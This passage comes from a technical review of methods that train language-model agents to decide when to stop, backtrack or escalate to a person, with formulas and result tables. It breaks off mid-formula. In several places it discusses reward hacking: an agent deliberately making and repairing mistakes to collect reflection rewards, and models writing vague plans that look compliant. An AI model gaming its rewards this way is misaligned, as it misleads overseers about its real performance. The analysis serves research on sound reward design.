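Another concern is that the reward punishes early answers far more than late ones. In the cups puzzle, a premature answer lowers the reward by 7.42, while a wasted step usually lowers it by about 0.2. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026), which studies agents that choose how many tools to acquire, provides a way to judge whether this imbalance is reasonable. It proves that a stopping rule's total loss is the sum of its wrong decisions to stop or continue, each weighted by the difference in payoff between the two options. In the cups puzzle, guessing between two cups reduces the expected payoff from 0.98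 to 0.50, a loss of 0.48, while an unnecessary lift loses about 0.02. The imbalance therefore suits this puzzle, but it would suit an agent much less well if every extra test were slow or expensive.

The agents' failures fit this pattern. Agents trained with RLVB left 19% of HiddenGames episodes unanswered, nearly all of them in MineSweeper, compared with 7% for the original models. One model left 81 MineSweeper games unanswered, and in 44 of them its last ten turns had added no evidence. On Pro-Worlds, the trained agents used 29 to 34 of their 35 moves on average. Like the sqlparse agent that kept retrying a write it had no permission to make, they had not learned to recognise when more work was pointless.

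They had also learned to stop, not just to keep going. On RoboQuest, they answered on 64 to 70% of turns when they had enough evidence, but on only 2 to 4% when they didn't. On the tabletop tasks, they took 2.6 to 3.1 steps per episode, close to the teacher's 2.5.

Sin and colleagues tried to reduce one model's wasted steps by penalizing them more heavily and making two related changes. The share of unanswered episodes fell from 19.3% to 15.1% on the HiddenGames tasks that require an answer, and from 11.6% to 6.0% on Pro-Worlds. Accuracy clearly improved only on RoboQuest, by 2.9 points.

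The method also needs a simulator with known rules. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because in the RoboQuest results, agents that practised on puzzles improved by almost 25 points on kitchen tasks where no posterior was available. But that doesn't mean the same puzzles would teach a coding agent when to stop debugging. The models tested are also far smaller than the ones companies now use as agents, and larger models may start with a smaller gap between their beliefs and their actions.

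### Making the decision outside the model

If a model's beliefs are good enough and only its decisions are poor, a developer could let other software make the decisions. Sin and colleagues tested a simple version of this without any training. The harness, the software that runs the agent, rejected the model's first answer and prompted it to check whether the evidence was sufficient. This raised the original models' accuracy by 6 to 11 points on RoboQuest but made little difference on the other two benchmarks. On the tabletop tasks, the models went back to work in only 2 to 17% of the checked episodes and repeated their answers in the rest.

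A stricter harness could block any answer given while the agent's stated belief lists several possibilities. This rule would miss 38 to 72% of the early answers on the tabletop tasks, because the agent's stated belief had already narrowed to one possibility in those cases.

Forcing an agent to act on its own judgments can work when those judgments are accurate. The agents in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) correctly judged the evidence that their tools returned but rarely stopped as a result. When the harness used those judgments to stop them, average success rose by 2.6 to 9.7 points for four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. Without the harness stopping them, some of the smaller models used whatever budget they had, and when it was doubled they made 61 to 71% more tool calls for no gain.

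The May 2026 study *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* is a larger test of outside control. Nine models rated their chance of solving each of 100 problems, before trying and again after answering. For most models, higher ratings went with higher accuracy, but no model consistently reasoned for longer on problems where its confidence was low.

The researchers then built a controller for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They fitted a simple classifier to the two ratings and the correctness of the answers on those 100 problems. On new questions, the classifier determines whether to accept an answer or have the model try again, for up to four attempts in total. On each retry, the model sees its earlier answers, ratings and reasons for doubt, but not its earlier reasoning, so that it doesn't repeat the same mistake. If there are several attempts, a separate call to the model picks one.

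The main test covered 1,859 questions in science, coding and visual reasoning.

| Procedure | Accuracy | Attempts per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Self-critique and revision | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Four attempts, combined by a model | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Confidence-based controller | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

Accuracy rose most on questions where the model had low confidence, from 16% to 42%. It rose from 36% to 55% on medium-confidence questions and fell from 67% to 64% on high-confidence ones.

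It is less clear how much of this benefit came from using confidence to decide when to retry. In a smaller test on 100 questions, the full system scored 47.0% (95% interval 37 to 57%), while retrying at random with the same average number of attempts scored 45.7%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making several attempts and choosing well among them. However, the controller was better than random at deciding when to stop after one attempt. The first answers it accepted were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% for random stopping.

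Of the nine models, only Sonnet 4.6 gave ratings that passed all the study's tests of discrimination and calibration. Another model's ratings might need more correction or contain no useful signal. The study used single questions, so it doesn't show whether the controller would help an agent through a long task.

The controller learned from final-answer labels alone, so a developer can make some use of confidence ratings that a model doesn't act on, without scoring the model's decisions or retraining it. But such a controller can act only on the model's ratings, and if it is removed, the model is no better at stopping than before.

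### Rewarding progress

Knowing when to stop also matters when there is nothing to look up. A reasoning model may reach the right answer to a mathematics problem and then continue for pages. To study this, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, divided a model's reasoning into segments, starting a new one at words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". They cut the reasoning off after different numbers of segments and made the model answer immediately.

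The test used a 32-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy rose steadily as the reasoning continued in solutions with 6 to 10 segments, but in those with 41 to 45, further segments often didn't improve the answer and sometimes made it worse. Stopping earlier and taking a majority vote over several quick answers worked better than continuing.

The paper measures this waste as cumulative regret. Let $J_j$ be the chance of a right answer if the model stops after segment $j$, and $J_j^*$ the best chance that any suitable model could achieve in the same number of segments. Over $k$ segments, the regret is

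$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \left(J_j^* - J_j\right).$$

$J_j^*$ is unknown during training, so the method, meta reinforcement fine-tuning (MRT), rewards progress instead. It gives each segment a bonus of $J_j - J_{j-1}$, the change the segment makes to the chance of success, on top of the usual reward for a correct final answer.

Suppose two solutions start with a 20% chance of success and end with 90%, and the best possible model would always be right.

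| | Chance of success after each segment | Regret | Bonus for each segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow solution | 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.1, 0, 0.6 |
| Fast solution | 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4, 0.3, 0 |

These solutions get the same outcome reward on average, although the fast one could have stopped a segment earlier. The bonuses show which segments helped, but they add up to 0.7 in both cases because the intermediate values cancel. A useless segment gets a bonus of zero, which leaves the total unchanged, so the bonuses give a model only a weak reason to stop.

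In the reinforcement learning version, training cuts a solution off at a random point and samples continuations from there. Half of these answer immediately, half keep reasoning, and the algorithm compares them all as one group. Like RLVB, this compares stopping with continuing from the same position, but the labels come from final answers, so nobody needs to know what the evidence supports.

Qu and colleagues trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models this way and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks.

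| Training | Average accuracy, DeepScaleR-1.5B | Average accuracy, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.5% | 44.9% |
| GRPO on outcomes | 55.0% | 46.0% |
| Outcome reward with a length penalty | 50.8% | not tested |
| MRT | 55.9% | 47.1% |

MRT's gains were 1.4 and 2.2 points, compared with 0.5 and 1.1 for GRPO. The paper describes them as two to three times GRPO's gains, which is true but makes them sound larger than they are. Both models had already been trained with reinforcement learning or on the output of a model trained that way, so they had less left to gain.

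The reduction in reasoning is more useful. GRPO needed 1.2 to 1.6 times as many tokens as MRT to reach the same accuracy, and MRT's regret stayed lowest even when the researchers made the models reason for twice as long as in training. MRT's solutions were only slightly shorter than GRPO's on average, as expected, since its bonus doesn't penalize useless segments. The length penalty shortened solutions more but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. MRT also needs extra computation during training to estimate the chance of success partway through a solution.

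*ESTAR* (2026) more directly rewards a model for stopping at the earliest point that still produces a valid answer. This makes sense in mathematics, where the problem already contains everything the model needs. In the cups puzzle, however, the earliest an agent could stop with a right answer is after a lucky guess, before lifting any cup, so the same reward could teach it to answer without looking.

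## Does it teach backtracking and recovery from errors?

An agent that has learned to look further before answering can still get stuck, because more looking doesn't help if its whole approach is wrong. It then has to backtrack. Whether it should do so depends on two forecasts. If its chance of success is $V_{\text{here}}$ from where it stands and $V_{\text{back}}$ from the point it would return to, and going back costs $c$, it should go back when

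$$V_{\text{back}} - c > V_{\text{here}}.$$

Suppose a coding agent has spent 20 steps patching the wrong function and now has a 20% chance of finishing the repair. Undoing its edits would bring that chance back to 60%, or 55% after a 5-point penalty for the extra time, so it should undo them. If the patch were nearly done and had an 80% chance of working, the same undo would be a mistake, even if the agent gave a thoughtful reason for it.

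Researchers could estimate both forecasts by sampling continuations, but this takes a lot of compute, so they have looked for signals that need less. Some methods reward behaviors that usually accompany good control, such as reflecting after a failure. Others separate control decisions from the rest of a model's output and concentrate training on them, sometimes rewarding only the final result.

### Rewarding planning, exploring and reflecting

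Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLVMR* that rewarding agents for success even when they took wasteful steps leaves them brittle on new tasks. In their method, reinforcement learning with verifiable meta-reasoning rewards, the agent tags its own steps with labels such as planning, exploration and reflection. A program uses fixed rules to reward tagged steps whose actions help solve the task, and training combines these rewards with the usual one for final success.

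Zhang and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulator, and ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments. A 7-billion-parameter model succeeded on 83.6% of the hardest set of unseen tasks, and the method set new records on both benchmarks. The trained agents also took fewer redundant actions and recovered better from errors, and the researchers attribute the gains to these changes.

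The success rate is good evidence that the agents learned more than how to write the right tags, since the tags have no effect in the simulated kitchen. It is weaker evidence that they learned to backtrack, because the training also rewards planning and exploration, and an agent that plans better makes fewer errors to recover from.

Any scheme like this also depends heavily on its rules. For example, a rule might give a reward of 0.1 whenever an agent reflects after a failed action and its next action works. The agent could then try to open a drawer that is already open, reflect, and do something harmless. Doing this ten times would earn as much reward as completing the task. Capping the number of these rewards would limit the damage, but the agent would still benefit from making a few mistakes on purpose.

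A bonus for progress avoids this loophole. Under the MRT bonus for reasoning segments, an action that lowers the chance of success reduces the reward by exactly as much as restoring that chance increases it, so a deliberate mistake and its repair add up to zero. But a progress bonus requires a resource-intensive estimate of the chance of success at each step, which behavior rules don't need.

### Rewarding an agent for keeping to its plan

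Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition as Reward*, reward a model partly for following a plan that it wrote itself. Before solving a problem, the model lists the facts it will need and writes a plan in short steps. If it gets stuck, it can add a "lookback", in which it states what was missing and supplies it. A larger model grades the whole attempt. The reward is

$$R = \frac{k+r}{n} + a(1-\lambda s) + y.$$

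The first term covers knowledge. GPT-5.1 listed $n$ facts that the problem requires, and the model named $k$ of them at the start and recovered $r$ more by looking back. In the second term, $a$ measures how closely the reasoning followed the plan, from 0 to 1. The shortcut indicator $s$ is 1 if the model bypassed the plan to reach its answer and 0 otherwise, and the researchers set the penalty $\lambda$ to 0.3. Finally, $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

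Two made-up attempts at the same problem show how the terms trade off.

| Attempt | Facts | Plan | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names 3 of 5 facts, recovers the other 2, follows its plan fully, answers wrongly | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Names 3 of 5 facts, half follows its plan, takes a shortcut, answers correctly | 0.60 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 1 | 1.95 |

The orderly wrong answer scores slightly higher, because the process terms are worth up to 2 points and correctness only 1.

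The plan term can penalize backtracking. An agent that discovers halfway through that its plan can't work should abandon it, but doing so lowers $a$ unless the grader accepts a revised plan in place of the original. The lookback rewards recovery only when the model recovers a missing fact. It doesn't help a model that has all the facts but is pursuing a hopeless approach.

On ten science and medical benchmarks, a 9-billion-parameter model averaged 64.6% before training, 65.0% after training with DAPO (a variant of GRPO), and 67.6% after DAPO with the new reward. A 4-billion-parameter model gained 1.2 points more from the new reward than from plain DAPO. Plan-following may account for little of these gains. The new reward also teaches the model which facts a stronger model identified as necessary, and that could raise scores on science and medical questions without improving control.

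### Displaying the behavior

*Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) argues that a model can earn most process rewards by showing the rewarded behavior without benefiting from it, because they reward steps that look like reflection or verification without estimating whether those steps contributed to success.

In theory, a model could easily exploit the plan-following reward. A vague plan, such as "consider the relevant facts, then answer", is nearly impossible to violate, so it would earn a high $a$ and avoid the shortcut penalty. The knowledge term also doesn't penalize irrelevant facts, so a model could list everything it knows about the subject. The formula doesn't require the grader to mark down vague plans, though a careful grader might.

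On long-context tasks, training improved the model's knowledge score by 17.2%, its plan-following score by 10.7% and its correctness by 9.8%. Because correctness also rose, the model didn't only learn to look better on the two process scores. Those scores could have risen more than correctness because part of their improvement was only in appearance, or because good planning only sometimes changed the answer. The averages can't distinguish these explanations.

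RLVMR is harder to exploit in this way because its rules reward actions, which have effects in the simulator, whereas the grader in *Metacognition as Reward* scores text. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues found that a model's written reasoning can have almost no effect on its answer, which suggests that this difference matters.

A developer can test whether a step is only for show by removing it and measuring how the success rate changes. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of continuations from a point where it has just written a reflection, and in 58% once the reflection is deleted. The reflection contributed 2 percentage points, but a reward for reflecting would have given it full credit. The counterfactual-credit paper bases its training method on interventions of this kind. They take about as much compute as other labels from sampled continuations, and the result can mislead if the deletion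 leaves a transcript unlike anything the model would normally write.

### Giving control its own segments

If outcome feedback falls short because it spreads one score over thousands of tokens, developers may not need to judge each control decision. They could separate those decisions from the rest of the output and train them on the final result. This is a middle option between supervising control directly and ordinary outcome training. If a controller trained this way does well, a lack of step labels can't have been the main obstacle.

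*From "Aha Moments" to Controllable Thinking* (Ha, Pu and colleagues, 2025) presents MERA, a method that separates control from reasoning. The model alternates between reasoning and control statements, in which it assesses its reasoning so far and decides whether to continue, backtrack or stop.

Existing models don't write in this form, so the researchers first built examples from about 5,000 mathematics problems. They cut a model's reasoning at turning words such as "wait", much as Qu and colleagues did. At each cut, the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote a control statement, and the original model continued from it. Fine-tuning on these sequences taught the original model to write both kinds of segment itself.

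The reinforcement learning stage, control-segment policy optimization (CSPO), changes GRPO in three ways:

- it compares and rewards segments separately instead of giving a whole rollout one score;
- it rewards a control statement for matching the meaning of a reference statement, as judged by GPT-4o, and for using the right format;
- it masks the reasoning, so that only tokens in control statements update the model.

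The mask matters because control statements make up little of the text. On AIME 2024, the trained 7-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 17 control statements of about 37 tokens each, or roughly 630 of 8,398 tokens (7.5%). Without the mask, the other 92.5% of tokens would also affect the same weights, mostly for reasons unrelated to control.

The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter model.

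| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 7,488 |
| Fine-tuning on the constructed sequences | 73.2% | 5,580 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 74.7% | 6,078 |
| Fine-tuning, then CSPO | 76.0% | 4,680 |

CSPO was 1.3 points more accurate than GRPO and used 23% fewer tokens. Ha and colleagues take this as evidence for optimizing control separately. But CSPO also introduced the reference statements, which are step labels for control decisions. The gains could come from better labels, more concentrated credit, or both, so they support direct supervision as much as the intermediate position.

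Some of the accuracy gain may simply come from shorter answers fitting within the token limit. Answers were capped at 16,384 tokens on AIME and 8,192 on the other mathematics benchmarks. The untrained model averaged 12,185 tokens on AIME 2024, so it probably ran out of space on some problems, and any method that shortened its reasoning would have let it solve a few of them.

These results are also weak evidence about backtracking in particular. The number of control statements on AIME 2024 fell from 44 to 17 per answer, which Ha and colleagues interpret as fewer pointless interventions, but the count doesn't separate useful backtracking from useless backtracking. Since accuracy rose, the model can't have lost much of the backtracking it needed, but we don't know whether it got better at choosing when to backtrack or just did it less.

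On a standard mathematics benchmark, building control into the model also worked better than leaving it to a separate helper model at run time, an approach used to construct the training data. The helper-model setup took 763 seconds per question, compared with 171 for MERA, and was 3.1 points less accurate.

### An uneven update to a single token

In *Thinkless*, Fang, Ma and Wang (2025) studied a much simpler control decision, which makes the effect of credit easier to see. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model begins every answer with one of two special tokens, which commits it to either a short answer or a long chain of reasoning. A right answer earns 1 in short mode and slightly less in long mode, and a wrong answer earns −1 in either.

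In its usual form, GRPO averages the contributions of a rollout's tokens over the length of the answer. If $\ell_0$ is the mode token's contribution to the training objective and $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_T$ are those of the remaining tokens, the rollout contributes

$$\frac{1}{T+1}\left(\ell_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t\right).$$

The mode token therefore has a weight of about 0.002 in a 500-token answer and 0.0001 in a 10,000-token answer. This difference in length alone gives the choice of short mode 20 times as much influence per rollout as the choice of long mode.

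Within 120 training updates, the number of long answers the model generated had fallen below 10, and it chose short mode for easy and hard problems alike. A calculation with the lengths above suggests why it couldn't recover. Given equally strong evidence for switching, a model that answers briefly 95% of the time shifts toward long reasoning about a tenth as fast as a model that reasons at length 95% of the time shifts toward short answers.

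The fix gives the mode token a fixed weight $\alpha$ and averages the rest separately:

$$\alpha\,\ell_0 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t.$$

With $\alpha = 0.001$, the collapse disappeared. The model first moved toward long reasoning, which was more accurate, and then shifted easier problems to short mode as its short answers improved. By the end, it used long reasoning on all AIME 2024 problems, 52% of MATH-500 problems and 13% of problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

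| Benchmark | Original model's accuracy | Tokens | Thinkless accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 28.0% | 18,063 | 27.3% | 7,099 |
| MATH-500 | 86.1% | 5,675 | 81.8% | 2,555 |
| GSM8K | 83.5% | 1,919 | 84.2% | 624 |

The savings are large, though a loss of 4 points on MATH-500 is a real cost.

This is the cleanest comparison between kinds of credit, because only the weighting changed, not the reward or the decision. Outcome feedback failed under one weighting and worked under the other, with no labels for which mode was right. So at least one apparent failure of outcome feedback to teach control was a flaw in how the algorithm distributed credit.

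The fix removed a bias between the two choices rather than making the mode token count for more overall, so "dilution" doesn't quite describe that flaw. The fix halves the mode token's weight for a 500-token answer and raises it only for answers longer than about 1,000 tokens. When Fang and colleagues tried a weight of 0.5, the model settled on modes sooner. They warn that this can assign problems to long reasoning before the model has had time to learn to answer them briefly.

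The decision in Thinkless also comes before any work has begun, whereas a model choosing whether to backtrack has to judge a half-finished attempt and may have to do so dozens of times in one rollout.

### A controller trained on results

*MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) moves control into a separate 4-billion-parameter model. A frozen reasoning model works on the problem, and at certain paragraph breaks the controller reads the text so far and picks one of four actions. It can let the reasoner continue, or tell it to be more concise, to skip unnecessary steps, or to conclude. None of these actions tells the reasoner to backtrack, although it may still do so unprompted when allowed to continue.

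The reward depends only on correctness and length. A wrong answer scores −1, and a right one scores 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.5, depending on how short it is compared with the other right answers to the same problem. If three right answers take 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, they score 1.5, 1.25 and 1. A wrong answer gets no bonus for being short, so cutting the reasoner off early raises the reward only if the answer is still right. Training masks the reasoner's tokens, updates only the controller, and leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

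With the 7-billion-parameter reasoner used in training, the controller raised average accuracy on seven mathematics, science and code benchmarks by 4.7 points and shortened the output by 53.3%. It also worked with reasoners not used in training, raising Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 2.9 points and halving the length of its output. With a 32-billion-parameter reasoner, accuracy stayed about the same and the output was 45.6% shorter.

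Wen and colleagues also used much larger models as the controller without training them for that role. The figures below are averages over five benchmarks with the 7-billion-parameter reasoner.

| Controller | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, untrained for control | 47.2% |
| GLM-5.2, untrained for control | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, untrained for control | 55.2% |
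| MetaCtrl | 62.8% |

The capable but untrained controllers did worse than no controller, mostly because they cut reasoning short on hard problems. MetaCtrl's own controller had the same fault before training. On the hardest level of MATH-500, it let the reasoner continue only 0.6% of the time and prompted it to be more concise 86.9% of the time. Training based on final results mainly taught the controller to intervene less, and it then let the reasoner continue 77.2% of the time.

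That is fairly strong evidence that decisions about whether to shorten or stop reasoning don't need step labels. It doesn't show that diluted credit was the original obstacle. A direct test would apply the same reward to the reasoner itself, with and without a mask. MetaCtrl's main comparisons don't isolate the mask's effect, because they also add a second model that reads and judges the work. Another useful baseline would be a controller that picks actions at random, with each action as frequent as it is under the trained controller.

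Concentrating credit on control decisions also doesn't distinguish the good decisions from the bad ones. If the controller correctly lets the reasoner continue nine times and then stops it too early, all ten decisions get the same negative advantage, as they would in ordinary GRPO.

The results depended heavily on the design of the outcome reward. Raising the maximum brevity bonus from 0.5 to 1 lowered average accuracy on the five benchmarks to 50.0%, compared with 58.0% with no controller. The standard setting was the only one tested that improved accuracy on all five. But its lead over two of the alternatives depends on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. On the other four benchmarks, those two were slightly more accurate on average but shortened the output less.

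### Learning to abandon a line of research

The closest evidence on backtracking in long tasks comes from research agents. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (Samanta, Efroni and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA, a system from Meta. An outer model reads selected evidence from a permanent record of the project, then either ends the project or writes a work order for the next investigation. A new agent carries it out and adds the results to the record. The outer model and the agent both start each round with an empty context, so the outer model has to decide again each time whether to keep pursuing the current direction.

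This arrangement changed behavior before any training. On a benchmark of olympiad-level proofs, GPT-5.5 scored 67.1% when it worked directly and 100% within MIRA. Making the direct version write as many tokens as MIRA closed most of the gap. The rest was concentrated in four problems, where MIRA more often returned to earlier evidence and tried alternatives. GPT-5.5 kept the same approach from one step to the next 95.8% of the time when it worked directly, compared with 77.2% within MIRA. Some failures to backtrack may therefore come from a context full of earlier work on one idea, and a developer can change that context without changing the reward.

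The researchers then trained the outer model's decisions, using the smaller Qwen-27B in every role. They did not change the agent that carries out the orders or the procedure that selects the evidence. One version of the training rewarded only final success, and another rewarded progress, defined as any improvement in the best result so far on an inexpensive proxy test. If the quality of the work goes from 0.2 to 0.5, drops to 0.3, returns to 0.5 and reaches 0.7, the progress rewards are 0.3, 0, 0 and 0.2.

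This progress reward suits backtracking. The agent loses no reward overall for trying a change that makes the work temporarily worse, and it can't gain reward by breaking something and then repairing it. The rewards also add up to the total improvement, so nobody has to judge whether individual decisions were wise.

A critic, a model that forecasts how much reward is still to come, helped assign credit for delayed results. The researchers varied where the critic made its forecasts and whether it gave a single number or a probability distribution. In the MIRA-AC version, one model serves as both critic and decision-maker. The table shows tasks solved out of 100 in three fields. The last column counts wins over untrained MIRA in 100 paired attempts at designing neural networks.

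| Reward | Critic | Symbolic regression | Physics | Causal discovery | Network design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | none | 50 | 8 | 76 | n/a |
| Final success | number, at each token | 55 | 9 | 79 | 49 |
| Final success | distribution, at each decision | 58 | 9 | 82 | 43 |
| Progress | number, at each token | 55 | 6 | 63 | 49 |
| Progress | number, at each decision | 50 | 6 | 84 | 46 |
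| Progress | distribution, at each decision | 59 | 8 | 76 | 53 |
| Progress | MIRA-AC | 60 | 10 | 48 | 58 |

In two comparisons relevant to the choice between labels and credit, neither more frequent rewards nor finer credit helped consistently. With the distribution critic, rewarding progress worked better than rewarding final success in two fields and worse in the other two. That comparison is imperfect because the progress reward used the proxy and the success reward used the true evaluation. With progress rewards and a single-number critic, forecasting per decision instead of per token greatly improved the score in causal discovery, made no difference in physics, and slightly lowered the other two scores. Many of these differences amount to a few tasks in a single training run, so they may be noise.

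MIRA-AC had the best results among the progress-trained versions in three fields, but in causal discovery the number of tasks it solved fell from 76 to 48. Another MIRA-AC policy, trained only on the other three fields, solved 84 causal discovery tasks, although its critic had seen tasks from that field. Samanta and colleagues take this as evidence that research strategy transfers between fields. It also suggests that training on a field's own proxy can make results worse.

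All the trained versions updated only the outer model's decisions, which made up 25.8% of the generated text in the main MIRA-AC runs. The table therefore can't show whether excluding the rest of the text helped.

A language model compared 400 pairs of runs without knowing which policy produced which run. After training, the share of runs that kept trying minor variants of an unproductive idea fell from 33.5% to 18.8%, and the share that included a test to distinguish between competing ideas rose from 16.8% to 28.0%. This is direct evidence that feedback on results can teach an agent to abandon a failing approach, though the model's labels may contain errors. The labels also don't prove that abandoning ideas sooner caused the better results.

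The trained agents also sometimes gave up too readily. In network design, their willingness to make large changes helped on tasks where the untrained agent was stuck, but hurt on others where patient refinement would have worked better. They had become more willing to go back, but did not always correctly compare the two chances of success in the rule for going back.

### Letting an agent try again

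Outcome feedback can also reward recovery if the outcome covers more than one attempt. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), an agent plays several episodes of the same task and writes a reflection on the feedback, which it can use in later episodes. Training rewards long-term success across episodes, so a failed first attempt that reveals something useful can earn credit when a later one succeeds.

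The method, called LaMer, outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning by 11% on Sokoban, 14% on MineSweeper and 19% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. It also generalized better to harder and unfamiliar tasks. Sokoban is a good test of recovery because the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one bad push can make a level unwinnable. The agent then has to recognize that the attempt has failed and apply what it learned to the next one.

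A useless reflection doesn't improve the next attempt, so no rule or judge has to decide whether a reflection was good. But the approach needs tasks that an agent can restart, such as coding tasks where it can restore an earlier version of its files. An agent that has emailed the wrong customer can't undo that, so it has to recover within the same episode.

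## Does training on the decision to escalate work?

When an agent can't undo a mistake, it may do better to hand the decision to someone else before it acts. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely the agent is to be right, how bad an error would be and how much of a burden a handover would be. Researchers have trained a model to combine these three factors almost perfectly, but getting a model to estimate its own chance of being right accurately has proved much harder.

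### The escalation threshold

Suppose an agent's decision has a probability $p$ of being right, an error costs $c_w$, and a handover costs $c_\ell$ in someone's time. If the person taking over always gets it right, the agent should hand over when

$$c_\ell < (1-p)\,c_w, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p < 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}.$$

The threshold is 75% if an error is four times as bad as a handover, and 90% if it is ten times as bad. The 60% threshold in the earlier repair example follows from the same rule.

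Overconfidence lowers the threshold that an agent applies in practice. If an agent is meant to hand over below a 75% chance of being right but overestimates its chances by 15 percentage points, it hands over only when the true figure is below 60%. It will then act alone on a decision with a 65% chance of being right. If a mistake is four times as bad as a handover, the expected loss from acting is 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 times the loss from a handover, so the agent should have handed over. An underconfident agent hands over too often and wastes people's time.

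From its handovers alone, we can't distinguish this overconfident agent from an accurate one that considers errors minor. Training on the decision could correct its behavior without correcting its belief, by teaching it to hand over whenever its estimate is below 90%. But this works only if the bias is about the same in every case.

The person taking over may also be wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the more general rule that the agent should hand over when its expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the loss from asking. If the expert is right 90% of the time, the 75% threshold falls to 65%.

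A developer can put these costs directly into training. *PACT* (2026), which covers robots that assist people, uses the loss

$$c_{\text{err}}\, e\, P(\text{don't ask}) + c_{\text{ask}}\, P(\text{ask}),$$

where $e$ is 1 if acting without asking would lead to an error and 0 otherwise. This is process feedback on the control decision itself. It requires a label for what would have happened without the question, which is exactly what a real handover hides.

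### The thresholds models already have

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, measured how eight language models from four families decide whether to act or escalate. The tasks, drawn from records of human decisions, were to predict whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a comment toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer. A fifth dataset, on moral dilemmas, served as a robustness check.

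Each model first made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The prompt usually included an accuracy figure, such as that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The researchers compared cases with different figures to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, which they call the model's implicit threshold.

All the models escalated less as the accuracy figure rose, but their thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. Size didn't predict caution, since the larger Qwen3.5 model had a higher threshold than the smaller one (81% compared with 56%), but GPT-5-nano was far more cautious than the larger GPT-5-mini. None of these thresholds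 is wrong in itself, because the basic prompt didn't include costs.

The researchers then removed the accuracy figure and inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. This measure is indirect, since removing the figure could change a model's caution as well as its confidence. Still, the errors clearly varied too much across conditions for a different threshold to fix them. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its accuracy was 80%, close to the true 78%, but its estimates in individual conditions ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

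### Teaching the rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next tested whether models could follow the 75% threshold. Some prompts stated that an error costs four times as much as escalating, and some runs let the model reason longer. The table shows how often each model made the right choice.

| Prompt and reasoning | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
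| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The fairest comparison is between the two rows that state the costs, because without them a model couldn't have known which threshold to follow. In those rows, extra reasoning helped both models apply the rule, adding 14.9 points for Qwen and 11.3 for GPT-5-mini.

The researchers then fine-tuned the Qwen model on worked calculations. Suppose the prompt gives an accuracy of 70% and says an error is four times as bad as a handover. The model learns to write that the error rate is 30%, so acting has an expected penalty of 4 × 0.30 = 1.2 handovers. That is worse than one handover, so it should escalate. Training covered three datasets and six penalty ratios from 2 to 50. The model then made the right choice 100% of the time on the film dataset, which it had not trained on.

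When the researchers removed the accuracy figure on two of the other datasets, the score fell to about 84%. The model kept doing the arithmetic correctly but made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. The 84% overstates how well the model did, because at most of the six cost ratios any guess in that range leads to the same decision, usually the right one. At a ratio of 4, where the guess matters most, the model was right only 48 to 68% of the time.

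The experiment therefore mainly tests whether a model can apply a rule to a probability given in its prompt, which is different from estimating its own chance of being right. A coding agent deciding whether to hand over a repair usually won't be given that probability.

The training labels do resemble the action score in the cups puzzle. They depend on the stated accuracy, so a lucky prediction earns no credit. But the study includes no model trained on outcomes. A reward that subtracted 4 for each error and 1 for each escalation would favor the same rule on average, and we don't know how much more data training with that reward would need. The study also includes no model trained on the decisions without the calculations, so we can't separate the value of the decision labels from that of the worked reasoning.

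### Handing over partway through

An agent on a longer task also has to choose when to hand the task over. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats this as an optimal-stopping problem, in which waiting has a penalty but brings new information. A small "junior" model works on a task while a separate program tracks the probability that it will succeed, using signals such as how uncertain the model is about its next word. When this probability falls below a threshold, the program passes the task to a larger "senior" model.

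At the last step, the threshold is

$$q - \frac{\gamma}{L},$$

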